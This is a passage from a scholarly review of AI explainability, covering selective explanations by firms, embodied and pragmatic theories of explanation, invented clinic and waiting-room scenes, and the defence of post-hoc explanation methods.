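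Their argument starts from the fact that a complex model has no single correct explanation for one decision. Different methods, and different settings of the same method, give different explanations, each of which can be technically defensible. The bank chooses which one the applicant sees, so it can pick one that makes the decision hard to contest, and the applicant has no way to detect this.

In the earlier example where either the heading or the missed promotion was enough to raise the probability of leaving, SHAP gave the heading a positive score and occlusion gave it 0. A firm that wanted to hide the heading's influence could use occlusion and report, truthfully, that deleting the heading made no difference.

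The more explanation methods a firm can choose from, the more easily it can find one that leaves out a factor such as age. Suppose a firm has 20 defensible combinations of method and settings, and each has a 10% chance of leaving age out of the main reasons. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one combination leaves out age would be about 88%. Results from related methods tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but the firm needs only one suitable result. Professional custom offers little protection, because the feature attribution users in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 16 different techniques, so an unusual choice would arouse little suspicion.

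An outside examiner could test the explanation, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that this would help much. At best, the examiner could confirm that the explanation is consistent with the decision, which can be true even of a selective explanation. An examiner who can run the model on many inputs needs the explanation less and would do better to test the decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should state what they want explanations to achieve and consider other ways to achieve it. The researchers see no alternative to banning opaque models in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained ones if society is unwilling to allow the operator of an opaque model any discretion.

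They wrote about models that make predictions from tables of data, but language models give a firm even more room to choose among explanations. A firm explaining a page of advice must also choose which part of the page to explain, how to turn text into a number, and whether to score words or sentences. Self-explanations are even easier to select, because the firm can ask the model again until it likes the answer. If the model rarely mentions an influence, as with some hints in the tests by Zaman and Srivastava, the firm would usually get an explanation that omits it on the first attempt. A firm could also instruct the model in advance not to mention certain factors.

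Other parts of the argument apply less well. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a model as one party because their interests usually align. With a chat assistant, the developer is often a separate company with no connection to the employee. The manager's relationship with the assistant is also largely cooperative at first, since a manager who wants a correct prediction benefits from learning that the heading affects the verdict. The conflict begins when the employee complains, and by then the manager may have reasons to prefer a different explanation.

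The employee may also be in a stronger position than the loan applicant. A bank's scoring model is usually private, while the employee's lawyer may be able to use the same assistant the firm used. With the original prompt and the same version of the model, the lawyer could vary the signs of age in the file and compare the verdicts without relying on the firm's explanation. This works only if the firm kept and discloses the prompt and the developer still offers that version.

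The Court's preferred kind of explanation, the counterfactual, also helps here because it is a definite claim that an opponent can test. But the firm can still choose which counterfactuals to disclose. It could truthfully tell the employee that a shorter commute would have changed the decision, and leave out that a younger age would have too.

Independent authorities can reduce the firm's control over the evidence. BEUC wants official guidelines under which a person first asks the deployer for an explanation, then complains to the national AI supervisory authority if the explanation suggests a breach. A deployer that refuses to explain would have to give its reasons by a fixed deadline. Under the amended EU rules, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation through the supervisory authority, which can request it from the developer or deployer. An equality body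 that obtained the firm's prompts this way could test the assistant on hundreds of altered files. The test could reveal an average effect of age that the firm had left out of every individual explanation.

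## The argument that explanation happens in use

An equality body that runs hundreds of altered files through an assistant learns how it behaves by acting on it, without asking for its reasons. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla and colleagues base a theory of explanation on this kind of activity. They think researchers have looked for explanations in the wrong place, inside the model, because people come to understand a system by working with it and with each other. Their argument is philosophical, and they illustrate it with short invented scenes. It has five steps:

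1. People understand a thing through what they can do with it.
2. What matters in a situation depends on the activity under way, so nobody can list it completely in advance.
3. A system is therefore explainable to its users to the extent that it gives them stable things to act on, with effects they can predict, check and dispute.
4. Chat assistants that answer any question in free text usually offer nothing of this kind.
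5. Looking inside the model does not fill the gap, because the work is slow and partial and because researchers bring their own categories to it.

They conclude that any claim to have made such an assistant explainable is provisional until its design gives people this kind of control over it.

### Affordances, context and participation

The psychologist James Gibson invented the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the affordance depends on both the surface and the sitter. Gibson argued in *The Theory of Affordances* that people perceive such possibilities directly. A person can see that a stone could serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer without first deciding what kind of thing it is.

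Pafla and colleagues make the stronger claim that activity "brings forth" objects, and that an object's boundaries and relevant parts change as people's skills and practices change. In their example, describing a hammer's wooden handle and metal head misses what makes it a hammer, since a plastic handle would work just as well. People know it as a hammer because they can swing it and have seen others drive nails.

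Gibson's view was less extreme. He held that an affordance does not change with the observer's needs, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has none to post. People can also get affordances wrong, as when someone walks into a closed glass door. Gibson's version is more useful for judging chat assistants because it lets testers settle whether an apparent control works, whatever its users believe. An assistant that always answers "why?" may mislead users as the glass door does, by appearing to give them access to the cause of its answer when it does not.

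The computer scientist Paul Dourish brought related ideas to software design. In *Where the Action Is* (2001), he argued that designers cannot determine what a system means, because users create and communicate meaning as they use it. He called this embodied interaction. Some readers took the name to mean physical gadgets, but in *Where the Action Was, Wasn't, Should Have Been, and Might Yet Be*, Dourish later stressed that ordinary computing with a mouse and keyboard is embodied too. Typing to a chat assistant must therefore also count, and the dispute is about how much the exchange lets people do.

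Dourish also criticised the way engineers think about context. Dourish, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, set out four assumptions behind software that responds to its surroundings, and an alternative to each:

| Context as information | Context as something people do |
|---|---|
| Software can record and encode it | It is a relation, since a fact is relevant only to some particular activity |
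| Designers can decide in advance what belongs to it | Its scope changes as the activity goes on |
| The same elements matter every time | It is particular to each occasion |
| It surrounds the activity and is separate from it | The activity itself produces and maintains it |

Two people discussing a book may ignore where they are until one remarks that the place is too public. Their location then becomes part of the conversation. Similarly, an employee's ninety-minute commute may be a minor detail in the personnel file until the firm announces that it is moving offices.

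The third source, *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007), describes a conversation over a video link with a short delay. One speaker praises a presentation, hears nothing, takes the silence for disagreement and tones down the praise. The other speaker then responds to the weaker version. The delay changes what they say to each other, although neither intended it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo use the term participatory sense-making for "the coordination of intentional activity in interaction", which can produce an understanding that neither person would have reached alone.

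Their definition of social interaction requires at least two autonomous agents. They call an agent autonomous if its own processes keep it in existence when those processes would otherwise run down, as in a living body. A chat assistant probably does not qualify. A user's exchange with it is closer to another of their examples, in which a person learns that a sponge is soft by squeezing it. Their theory therefore supports the idea that users learn about an assistant by probing it and that colleagues can make sense of it together. It gives much less support to the idea that the assistant could be a partner in that process.

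### A score that staff can edit

Pafla and colleagues apply their account to an urgent-care clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic adds up four yes-or-no entries and fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more. One entry is the result of an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity. Another is the level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A nurse, Priya, enters a patient's details while the troponin test is still pending, and updates them when it comes back raised:

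| Entry | Weight | Troponin pending | Troponin raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECG | +1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised troponin | +1.0 | No | Yes |
| Age over 65 | +0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Clear non-cardiac cause | −1.0 | No | No |
| Total | | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fast-track? | | No | Yes |

When Dana, the physician, asks why the patient is now on the fast track, Priya can answer that the ECG is abnormal and the troponin is raised. Dana can check this against the rule and see what would have reversed the decision.

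The clinic later adds a chat assistant. Given the same information, it recommends fast-tracking, cites the patient's age and ECG, and treats the troponin as uncertain. Dana asks what would change the recommendation, and it replies that a normal troponin and a less worrying ECG could. Dana then asks what would happen if only the troponin changed from raised to normal. The assistant replies that "it depends on the overall picture", but that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. When Priya enters the raised result, the recommendation and its reasons change, but the staff have no fixed set of factors to check the change against.

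Pafla and colleagues would call the entries in the score affordances, because staff can edit them and know what effect the edit will have. The assistant's reasons use the same medical vocabulary but don't commit it to anything in particular. They may correctly describe how its answer depends on the troponin, but nothing guarantees this. Even if the assistant used the clinic's score to reach its answer, staff could be unable to see the rule in its prose.

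They add that the example illustrates a standard, whether people can inspect, change and hold to account some lasting structure in the system. It does not mean that linear models are good and language models are bad. A system can meet this standard and still make poor decisions. The score records a pending test as "no", just as it would a normal result. For an older patient with an abnormal ECG, the assistant's more cautious answer might be safer. Everyone at the clinic can see that an abnormal ECG counts for 1.0, but the rule contains no evidence that 1.0 is the right weight or 2 the right threshold.

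The visible weights are also slightly misleading. Only two of the 16 combinations of the four yes-or-no entries reach the threshold. Both include an abnormal ECG, raised troponin and no clear non-cardiac cause, and they differ only in age. Being over 65 therefore adds half a point but can never change the decision. A patient who heard that age was part of the score could easily believe that it mattered to the decision. But anyone can work this out with a pencil in a few minutes, which is an advantage over the chat assistant.

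The clinic could investigate the assistant in a similar way, but it would take more effort. It could keep the rest of the prompt fixed and run each of the 16 combinations 60 times, for 960 runs in total. If all 60 runs of a combination gave the same recommendation, the true rate of exceptions would probably be below about 5%. Staff would then have a table of edits and effects, much like the one they can work out from the score. The results would hold only for that version of the model and that wording, so the table would not cover a prompt to which a nurse had added a sentence about the patient's history.

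How dependably a model responds to edits is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. The simulatability experiments already do so in part, and the predictors' remaining errors show how far models fall short of a rule with fixed effects. The dependability required varies with the decision. A manager choosing whom to invite to a training course may accept more exceptions than a clinic treating chest pain.

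### A queue that falls apart

In the clinic example, a person wants to know how a system will respond to a change. Pafla and colleagues use another invented scene to show an explanation that serves a different purpose. Kai takes ticket 18 in a waiting room and sits down. The screen shows 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44. People ask each other whether it is broken. Some go to the desk to argue their case, and others stand near the entrance so they won't be missed.

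An AI assistant displays the message "Triage override applied" with a list of factors such as stronger symptoms and higher risk. The arguments continue, because people want to know who decides what is serious and how many more exceptions there will be. Then Mae, the senior clerk, tells the room that there has been a bus accident, the next two calls will also be emergencies, and ticket order will resume after that. She points to a banner that shows when an override is happening and which ticket comes next, and asks anyone whose symptoms get worse to come to the desk. The screen calls number 10 and people sit down again.

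The assistant's reasons may have been accurate, but they failed because people still did not know what to expect or do. People could not tell from a list of risk factors whether the out-of-order numbers meant triage, a software fault, favouritism or a new policy. Mae announced the exception, limited it to two calls and gave people a way to tell when it was over. Pafla and colleagues argue that, besides informing people, this restored the queue itself by restoring their shared expectations, since a queue exists only while people treat it as one.

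An explanation can achieve this without being true. If a software fault had scrambled the numbers and Mae had wrongly blamed an accident, people might have sat down just as readily. Her prediction protected them because they could all check it. If the screen had called 52 after the two emergencies, everyone would have seen that something was wrong. But they could check only the order of the calls. If the triage software underrated the symptoms of patients who spoke little English, the room could stay calm without anyone finding out.

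The scene is also weak evidence that clerks succeed where software fails, because Pafla and colleagues wrote both the assistant's unhelpful message and Mae's helpful one. They present their scenes as demonstrations, which can show what an explanation might need to do but not how often real ones do it. The research tradition they draw on includes stronger empirical work. Dourish recounts in *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing* that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman used material from experiments with photocopiers to show that people work out what to do from moment to moment instead of following a plan. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) discussed the hope that computers might "explain themselves", and linked intelligibility to finding and repairing differences in understanding. A comparable study of chat assistants would record what staff in real clinics do when a recommendation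 makes no sense to them.

### Whether more context would be enough

An obvious reply is that the waiting-room assistant just lacked information. With a video feed of the room, news of local emergencies and some knowledge of how people react to long waits, it could have mentioned the bus accident and said much the same as Mae.

Pafla and colleagues accept that this might work if people paid attention to the screen, but they argue that added context helps only if it lets the system take part in organising the room. They contrast this with the usual way of improving language models, through more training text, more computing power and longer prompts. This lets a model produce what a competent person would say in more situations, but does not make it answerable for what happens next, which they call "having skin in the game".

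Pafla and colleagues ask for systems that are constrained by their surroundings, that respond to the consequences of their actions, and that people can probe, contest and repair. In the waiting room, the banner would have to reflect the order in which the screen will call people, and a clerk who corrected a mistaken override would see the next call change. Pafla and colleagues complain that explanations today mostly run in one direction, and that a user's correction rarely visibly changes what the system does next in the same task.

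Responsiveness to consequences is the least clear of these conditions. The clinic's score is their example of an explainable system, but its weights would stay the same even if it delayed treatment for someone having a heart attack. The condition makes more sense if it applies to the clinic as a whole, including the staff who notice the delay, change the rule and confirm that the change has worked. A firm using an ordinary chat assistant could then meet it if someone kept the prompts, heard complaints, had the authority to change how managers use the assistant, and reran old files after any change. A small example would be removing the heading "Retention risk review" from every file and then checking the verdicts.

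Pafla and colleagues also distrust fixed tests. They argue that once a test becomes a benchmark, developers can train larger models to pass it without the models gaining the ability it was meant to measure. They still think explanations can be judged, by whether they help people probe, coordinate and repair in real use. Researchers could measure how many wrong recommendations staff notice and how long corrections take, and track whether the same errors return. Developers could try to game these measures too, but that would be harder than gaming a fixed list of questions.

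### Two obstacles to looking inside

Pafla and colleagues examine Anthropic's attribution graphs and see two obstacles to finding things users can act on in a model's internal features.

One obstacle is practical: the graphs need expert work by hand, and most prompts yield no readable one. Pafla and colleagues put the success rate at about 35%, higher than the "about a quarter" that Lindsey and colleagues reported for their own work. A nurse with a patient waiting can't use a method that takes this much labour and usually fails. This obstacle may shrink as the tools improve. Natural language autoencoders already need no labelling by hand, although they make many false statements.

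The other obstacle is that the categories in a graph may come from the researchers. Pafla and colleagues take this criticism from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who called the mistake an inscription error. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, a review of Smith's book, explains that a theorist makes this error by imposing assumptions on a computer system and then mistaking them for discoveries about it. Toribio's example is AM, a mathematics program that seemed remarkably successful. Its programmer, Douglas Lenat, later conceded that much of the success came from the programming language LISP, in which a good deal of mathematical knowledge was already implicit.

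Pafla and colleagues see a similar risk when researchers group features and name the group "Texas" or "say a capital". They also find it somewhat ironic that interpretability researchers are now trying to put categories back into AI. Early AI researchers tried to write down the world's categories by hand and produced brittle systems, and neural networks did better partly because they learned from data without such a scheme.

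The partly random controls for sparse autoencoders and the natural language autoencoder that was first trained on implausible statements and kept producing them both support this criticism. In both cases, people could easily have mistaken something the method supplied for something it found.

The Dallas experiment is harder to dismiss as an inscription error. Lindsey and colleagues chose the label "Texas", but they did not choose the model's answer when they swapped in the features for California. An inscription error requires that the theorist's label is never tested against the system's behavior. This label was tested, and the model gave the answer expected from it. The charge still applies to labels that nobody has tested this way, and to the choice of which features to group and which to leave out.

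The fact that people supplied the categories can't be an objection in itself. Smith wanted a philosophy that took no assumption for granted, and Toribio concludes that Smith's own account doesn't meet that demand. Pafla and colleagues note that even Smith thought some sorting of the world in advance was unavoidable. The clinic's score depends on it too, since somebody decided that "over 65" was a category and that an ECG is either abnormal or not. The charge doesn't apply to the score, because the people who made it put those categories there openly. Pafla and colleagues do worry about what happens later, when an institution builds such categories into its systems and begins to treat people accordingly. For example, a manager's shorthand such as "retention risk" could come to be treated as a fact about an employee.

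They have a deeper reason for thinking that internals are the wrong place to look. If activity creates the things that need explaining, no list of a model's features can contain them. This is convincing for the queue but less so for the assistant's output. Toribio distinguishes a piece of metal, which is gold because of its atoms, from a piece of wood, which is a queen in chess because of the rules of the game. Many things depend on both what they are made of and their setting, including the word "fast-track" on the clinic's screen. Examining the internals can help explain why that word appeared, since the model's parameters and the prompt determine this. But the activations don't contain the clinic's practices, which determine that the word counts as a recommendation and that a nurse should act on it.

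### Who needs the internal causes

Pafla and colleagues limit their argument to everyday use of chat assistants for long answers. They accept that post-hoc methods help experts with bounded tasks, where an explanation refers to something definite that the expert can inspect and change. They cite successes such as explanations that exposed bias linked to particular words, highlighted medically meaningful regions in brain images, or improved the calibration of groups judging whether mushrooms were edible. They also see promise in large models that have editable intermediate steps or records of the tools they used.

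This concession follows from Gibson's point that an affordance depends on who is perceiving it. An engineer can use an attribution graph to choose a feature, suppress it and watch the output change, but the manager can't do anything with the same graph. Pafla and colleagues suggest that researchers should call highlights, rationales and internal diagrams explanations only when they work as affordances. By that standard, a diagram can be an explanation for one person and not for another, so researchers should state whom they have in mind.

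Users also cannot fix some faults, whatever controls they have. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, a user could only ask again. Developers used descriptions of its activations to find the faulty training examples behind this behavior, which they could then correct. Auditors face a different problem, because two assistants might respond identically to every edit an auditor tries but differ on one that nobody thought of. Evidence about what each model computes could help the auditor choose the next edit, even if it were too unreliable to establish whether the assistants differ.

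Users also need to know what is happening inside a system to control it. Dourish, Adler and Smith, two of whom Pafla and colleagues rely on, made this case in the 1990s in *Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts*. In one of their examples, a photocopier runs out of paper halfway through making six double-sided copies of a twenty-page document. It may have finished three complete copies or half of each of the six, and the user needs to know which before deciding what to do. In another, someone is copying a file to another computer, and the progress bar reaches 40% before an error message reports that the other computer is unavailable. Most likely none of the file arrived, because the bar was measuring how much the first computer had read from its own disk.

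To solve such problems, Dourish and colleagues proposed that a system should provide an "account" of its behaviour. The account can leave out details and suit a particular user, as long as it fits everything that user can observe. It must also be causally connected to the system, so that changing either one changes the other. They were writing about copiers and file systems, whose designers know how they work. Nobody can yet build such an account for everything inside a language model, but the requirement of a causal connection still applies to any control that a developer adds to a chat assistant. Suppose the assistant showed the manager a list of the details it was using, with a box beside each one, and the manager unticked "Retention risk review". If the heading stayed in the prompt and still affected the verdict, the box would mislead the manager, as the progress bar misled its users.

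## Pragmatic and participatory accounts, and the defence of post-hoc explanation

A working box beside "Retention risk review" would show the manager how the heading affects the assistant's verdict, but it wouldn't tell the employee why a colleague got the place on the training course. Pragmatic theories of explanation start from this difference and hold that the quality of an explanation depends partly on who asks, what they ask and why they want to know. A firm could use this to justify giving people whatever account satisfies them, so it matters where each theory requires the account to be true.

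### Explanations as answers to why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question concerns a fact and has a contrast class (what might have been the case instead) and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of information would answer it. People usually leave both unstated. In one example, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This reply gives the father the information he needs if the two are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, but it is impudent if he wants to know whether they are expecting company.

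An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the fact, X is the contrast class and A is the reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, van Fraassen required P and A to be true and the other members of X to be false. A must also make P more probable relative to the alternatives and compare well with other possible answers. The background theory can be false. Van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's theory explains the tides, although it does not fit the orbit of Mercury.

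Van Fraassen also argued that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow. In van Fraassen's story, however, a maid claims that the owner built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed. The shadow now seems to explain the height. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied in 1987 that the owner's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. On their reading, the context has changed the question but not the causal relations.

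Their more general objection was that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain the time of a person's death. A defender can answer that current science rules out astral influence. This answer is weaker for language models, because scientists have settled much less about which facts about a model are relevant to its output.

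According to the encyclopedia, nearly every theory of explanation can accept that people's interests determine what they want explained, but it is much more controversial to claim that interests also determine whether a given answer to a fully specified question is explanatory.

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) gives a pragmatic account that begins with the act of explaining. For Achinstein, people explain something when they give what they believe is a correct answer to a question, intending to make the matter understandable to someone. A person who is sincerely mistaken has still explained, though badly, while a liar has only pretended to. It is doubtful whether a chat assistant has such beliefs and intentions. If it does not, it is not explaining when it states its reasons, though a person might use those reasons in explaining.

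### One verdict and three questions

Tim Miller brought this work into AI research in a 2019 review of philosophy and the social sciences. Miller concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, that they pick out one or two causes from many, and that they fit an explanation to what the listener already believes. The assistant's verdict on the employee can therefore prompt several different questions. Suppose again that the verdict changes from "likely" to "unlikely" when someone deletes the heading:

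| Who asks | Question | Relevant information | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model answer "likely" with the heading and "unlikely" without it? | Causes in the model and its training | In the training data, documents with such headings usually ended in a resignation |
| Manager | Why "likely" for this employee and "unlikely" for a colleague with a similar record? | Differences between the two files | Only this file has the heading |
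| Employee | Why did the colleague get the place on the course instead of me? | Decisions that people at the firm made | The manager relied on the verdict without testing it |

The developer's answer would be little use to the employee, whose own answer would not help the developer repair the model. But all three answers depend on the claim that the heading affected the verdict. If it did not, the developer would be looking for a fault that does not exist, the manager would gain nothing by deleting the heading, and the employee would be complaining about the wrong thing.

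The manager might also ask why this employee would want to leave, which is a question about the employee, not the assistant. The missed promotion could be the right answer even if deleting any mention of it from the file leaves the assistant's verdict unchanged.

Some feature attribution scores also rely on a contrast, but the method supplies it as a baseline, such as an empty file or a row of zeros. This contrast is odd because few managers want to know why the assistant answered "likely" rather than whatever it would have answered for an empty file.

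### Explainability for a purpose

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turned these ideas into a definition of explainability for AI. In their account, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw certain inferences about the system, namely those that serve the purposes at issue in the conversation. Anyone who claims that a system is explainable should therefore be able to say who the audience is, what purpose the explanation serves, which inferences it supports, and who must provide what information.

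Nyrup and Robinson applied the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. Its predictions were 88% accurate on patients outside the training data. The model adds up nine weighted inputs, which describe the patient's clinical history and activity in named regions of the brain. Its developers called it interpretable, and Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is explainable to neuroscientists, who can compare the weights with earlier findings.

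A doctor deciding whether to use the model at a hospital with different patients has a harder problem, because depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and experience of meditation can affect activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on. Nobody knows whether such differences would make its predictions unreliable. A doctor who also has a conflicting blood test result needs to know whether the test and the model measure the same underlying process. More information about the model's arithmetic would not help either doctor, because they lack knowledge about the brain. Inherently interpretable models therefore do not solve every problem of explanation, even when a person can do the whole calculation by hand.

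Nyrup and Robinson list five obstacles to explanation: secrecy, an audience's lack of technical vocabulary, complexity, inputs that do not match familiar concepts, and missing knowledge of the subject. They illustrate the last two with a system that predicts congestion at a road junction from camera images. If it relies on pixels scattered across several cameras, its rule matches no familiar concept. If it relies on a car park in another part of the city, people can recognise the input but do not understand why it should predict congestion. A label on an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might link the item to a familiar concept without supplying the missing knowledge of the subject.

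The 2026 revision of the framework, *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* by Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, treats explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. It judges explanations by both their faithfulness and their fit with the participants' goals, tools and circumstances. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) similarly argues that timing, tone, persona and the earlier conversation help determine whether an explanation works, and supports this with illustrative scenarios. But tone could also make a false explanation more convincing.

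Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, offer designers a procedure for deciding who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They match attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders to developers, and counterfactuals to auditors, professionals who use a model's output and the people it affects. This is a sensible starting point, but broad roles can mislead. Their table rates affected people as low in both technical and subject knowledge, but when a model predicts whether an employee will resign, the employee probably knows more than anyone else about their own plans.

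### Causes outside the model

Some explanations of a model's behaviour lie in its training data or in the organisation that uses it. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, cite a facial recognition system that misclassified women of colour more often than other people. The make-up of its training data can explain this disparity. They argue that the system to be explained usually includes people as well as software, because people choose the inputs and decide what to do with the output.

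In Ehsan and Riedl's main example, a salesman called Aziz uses an AI tool that recommends a price and lists the factors behind it. Aziz offers that price and the client walks out. Ehsan and Riedl propose adding a record of who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why. Aziz would then have seen that more than 65% of colleagues had rejected the tool's price, and that a director had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. Ehsan and Riedl report that such records helped people in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge how far to trust an AI's advice.

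The record helps explain why the bid failed, but not why the tool recommended that price. If colleagues rejected good advice for bad reasons, the record could also lead others to repeat their mistake. But for the employee in the personnel case, an organisational record might be the most useful evidence available. It could show that managers accepted nearly every "likely" verdict, or that the firm began using the heading only for staff whom someone already doubted.

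Ehsan and Riedl also recommend telling users about mismatches between a system's design and its use, such as when a product sold in South Asia was trained on data from North America. They compare this to mapping the parts of a house that the Wi-Fi doesn't reach. Such a map shows people where to expect failures, though it doesn't explain any particular one.

### Explanations that emerge from interaction

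Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, go further and reject the idea that explanations already exist inside a model before anyone finds them. They draw on agential realism, a theory the philosopher Karen Barad developed from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. In some experiments, whether light produces a wave-like pattern depends on what the apparatus measures. Barad generalised this into the view that observer, instrument and object do not exist as separate things before they come together in a particular practice. On this view, an explanation of a language model emerges from the model, the tool, the interpreter and the setting together.

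Morreale and colleagues, like Pafla and colleagues, warn that researchers can mistake their own categories for discoveries. They examined a group of features that researchers had labelled "Michael Jordan" in an attribution graph. Some responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Jordan.

The modest version of their claim has good support. Occlusion and SHAP can give the same heading different scores, and changing the baseline can change them again, so the tool does help produce the explanation. The stronger claim, that there is nothing definite to find beforehand, is harder to accept. If deleting the heading changes the verdict, it will do so for both a lawyer and the manager, whatever they expect. Even the criticism of the "Michael Jordan" label depends on facts about when those features are active, which anyone with access to the model can check.

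Morreale and colleagues propose interfaces that show several explanations, even contradictory ones, and let people work out a meaning between them. They illustrate this with an imagined tool for generating music, where there may be no single right interpretation. A person contesting a decision about their job also needs a way to find out which of the contradictory explanations is wrong.

### What it means to participate

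Most of these accounts give people some part in explanation, but they ask for very different things:

| Account | What participation means |
|---|---|
| Van Fraassen | The questioner's interests set the contrast and what counts as relevant |
| Nyrup and Robinson | Whoever is discussing explainability sets the purpose, which may not be the audience's own |
| Dhar and colleagues | Designers work out what each group needs and choose an explanation for it |
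| Nyrup and colleagues | People shape the explanation by interacting, with their own goals and tools |
| Ehsan and Riedl | Users add their decisions and reasons to a shared record, and can act on or contest the output |
| Morreale and colleagues | Interpreters help bring the explanation into being |
| The embodied account | People can change the system, predict the effect and repair mistakes |

Choosing the question, shaping the explanation and having power to change the system are different forms of involvement, and staff can have one without the others. The employee might choose the question, discuss the answer at length and still be unable to get the heading removed. A staff representative might persuade the firm to ban the heading from every file without anyone receiving an explanation of any verdict. A firm that says it has "involved" its staff could mean any of these things, but only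 a change to the files or to how managers use the assistant would affect the next verdict.

Nyrup and Robinson deliberately do not start from what the audience wants, because people can disagree about what an audience ought to be able to do. Their account therefore lets a regulator insist that employees be able to contest verdicts even if few ask to, but it also lets a firm decide, without consulting its employees, that the purpose of an explanation is reassurance.

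### The defence from idealisation

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts much of Rudin's objection that a simpler imitation of a model must be wrong in some cases. It also cites proofs that finding concise and faithful explanations is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. But science constantly uses simplifications that are strictly false, and Oh argues that explanations of models can produce understanding in the same way.

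The argument distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the natural process it has learned to approximate. Rudin and others judge a simplified explanation by how closely it matches the model, but a scientist is often more interested in whether it leads to something true about the process. Two principles describe how it can. "Mediated understanding" means that an explanation suggests a hypothesis, which researchers test against the world, while their knowledge of the subject guides their choice of explanation method. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation needs to be true only within stated limits.

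Oh's example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. The researchers trained models on images of the tissue and used attention and attribution methods to see what the models relied on. The most accurate model focused on nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, rather than on the insulin-producing beta cells that have dominated theories of the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the clusters of hormone-producing cells and found it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

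The measurement makes this convincing, because the distance between the cells would still have been shorter even if the highlighted regions had been a poor account of how the model worked. An explanation that only has to suggest where to look can therefore contain errors and still be valuable.

Oh limits the argument to models that make scientific predictions and excludes generative ones, but a similar process has worked for a chat model. Using a tool whose descriptions often contain false details, researchers traced Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. They were studying the model itself and could check the training data.

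Two of Oh's other arguments are less persuasive. Oh points out that an inherently interpretable model also simplifies the world. But a firm that uses such a model to make a decision can still state correctly how the model reached it, whereas a post-hoc explanation may be wrong about that as well as about the world. Oh also notes that human experts rationalise their judgements, and that few people would replace all experts with fixed rules. This comparison shows that imperfect explanations can be worth having, but it gives no reason to believe a particular one. Oh argues more persuasively that researchers can test an AI system's internal states systematically, which they can't do with an expert's mind.

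The comparison with idealisation also sets a demanding standard, because physicists who use Newton's theory for the tides know roughly where it fails. Oh expects people who use post-hoc explanations to know the same about them, but the impossibility theorem for feature attribution shows that users often cannot work this out from the scores alone. Oh takes the theorem as a reason to prefer methods designed for a specific question, and admits that nobody has yet made "bounded factivity" measurable. The defence therefore succeeds for explanations that people go on to test, but gives much less support to scores or reasons that a firm presents as final.

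### Judging explanations by action, or verifying the output

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose judging self-explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. They think current tests of faithfulness are unreliable for language models. A model may answer differently on a second run or after someone removes a comma, and it may still classify a review as positive after a tester deletes every positive word.

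They suggest three uses for self-explanations. A model could put the results of a more faithful method into plain language, with checks to stop it adding false causes. It could present evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. Different models could argue for different views. In these uses, people take part by judging the arguments.

Herrewijnen and colleagues' position on faithfulness depends on how an explanation is used. They describe self-explanations as "questionably faithful" but potentially highly actionable, but also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These statements are compatible if an explanation can be about either the subject matter or how the model reached its answer. A doctor weighing an argument for a diagnosis needs the medical evidence to be correct, whether or not it produced the model's answer. A developer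 looking for a fault, or an employee contesting a verdict, needs to know what produced the model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that actionability should supplement faithfulness, not replace it.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose largely giving up post-hoc explanation as a way to win users' trust. Qualified experts would instead test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance. People could then rely on the system without understanding it, as they do with many medicines. Afroogh and colleagues do not reject explanation tools for debugging, and they want research on models' internals to continue, but without claims that it explains the world.

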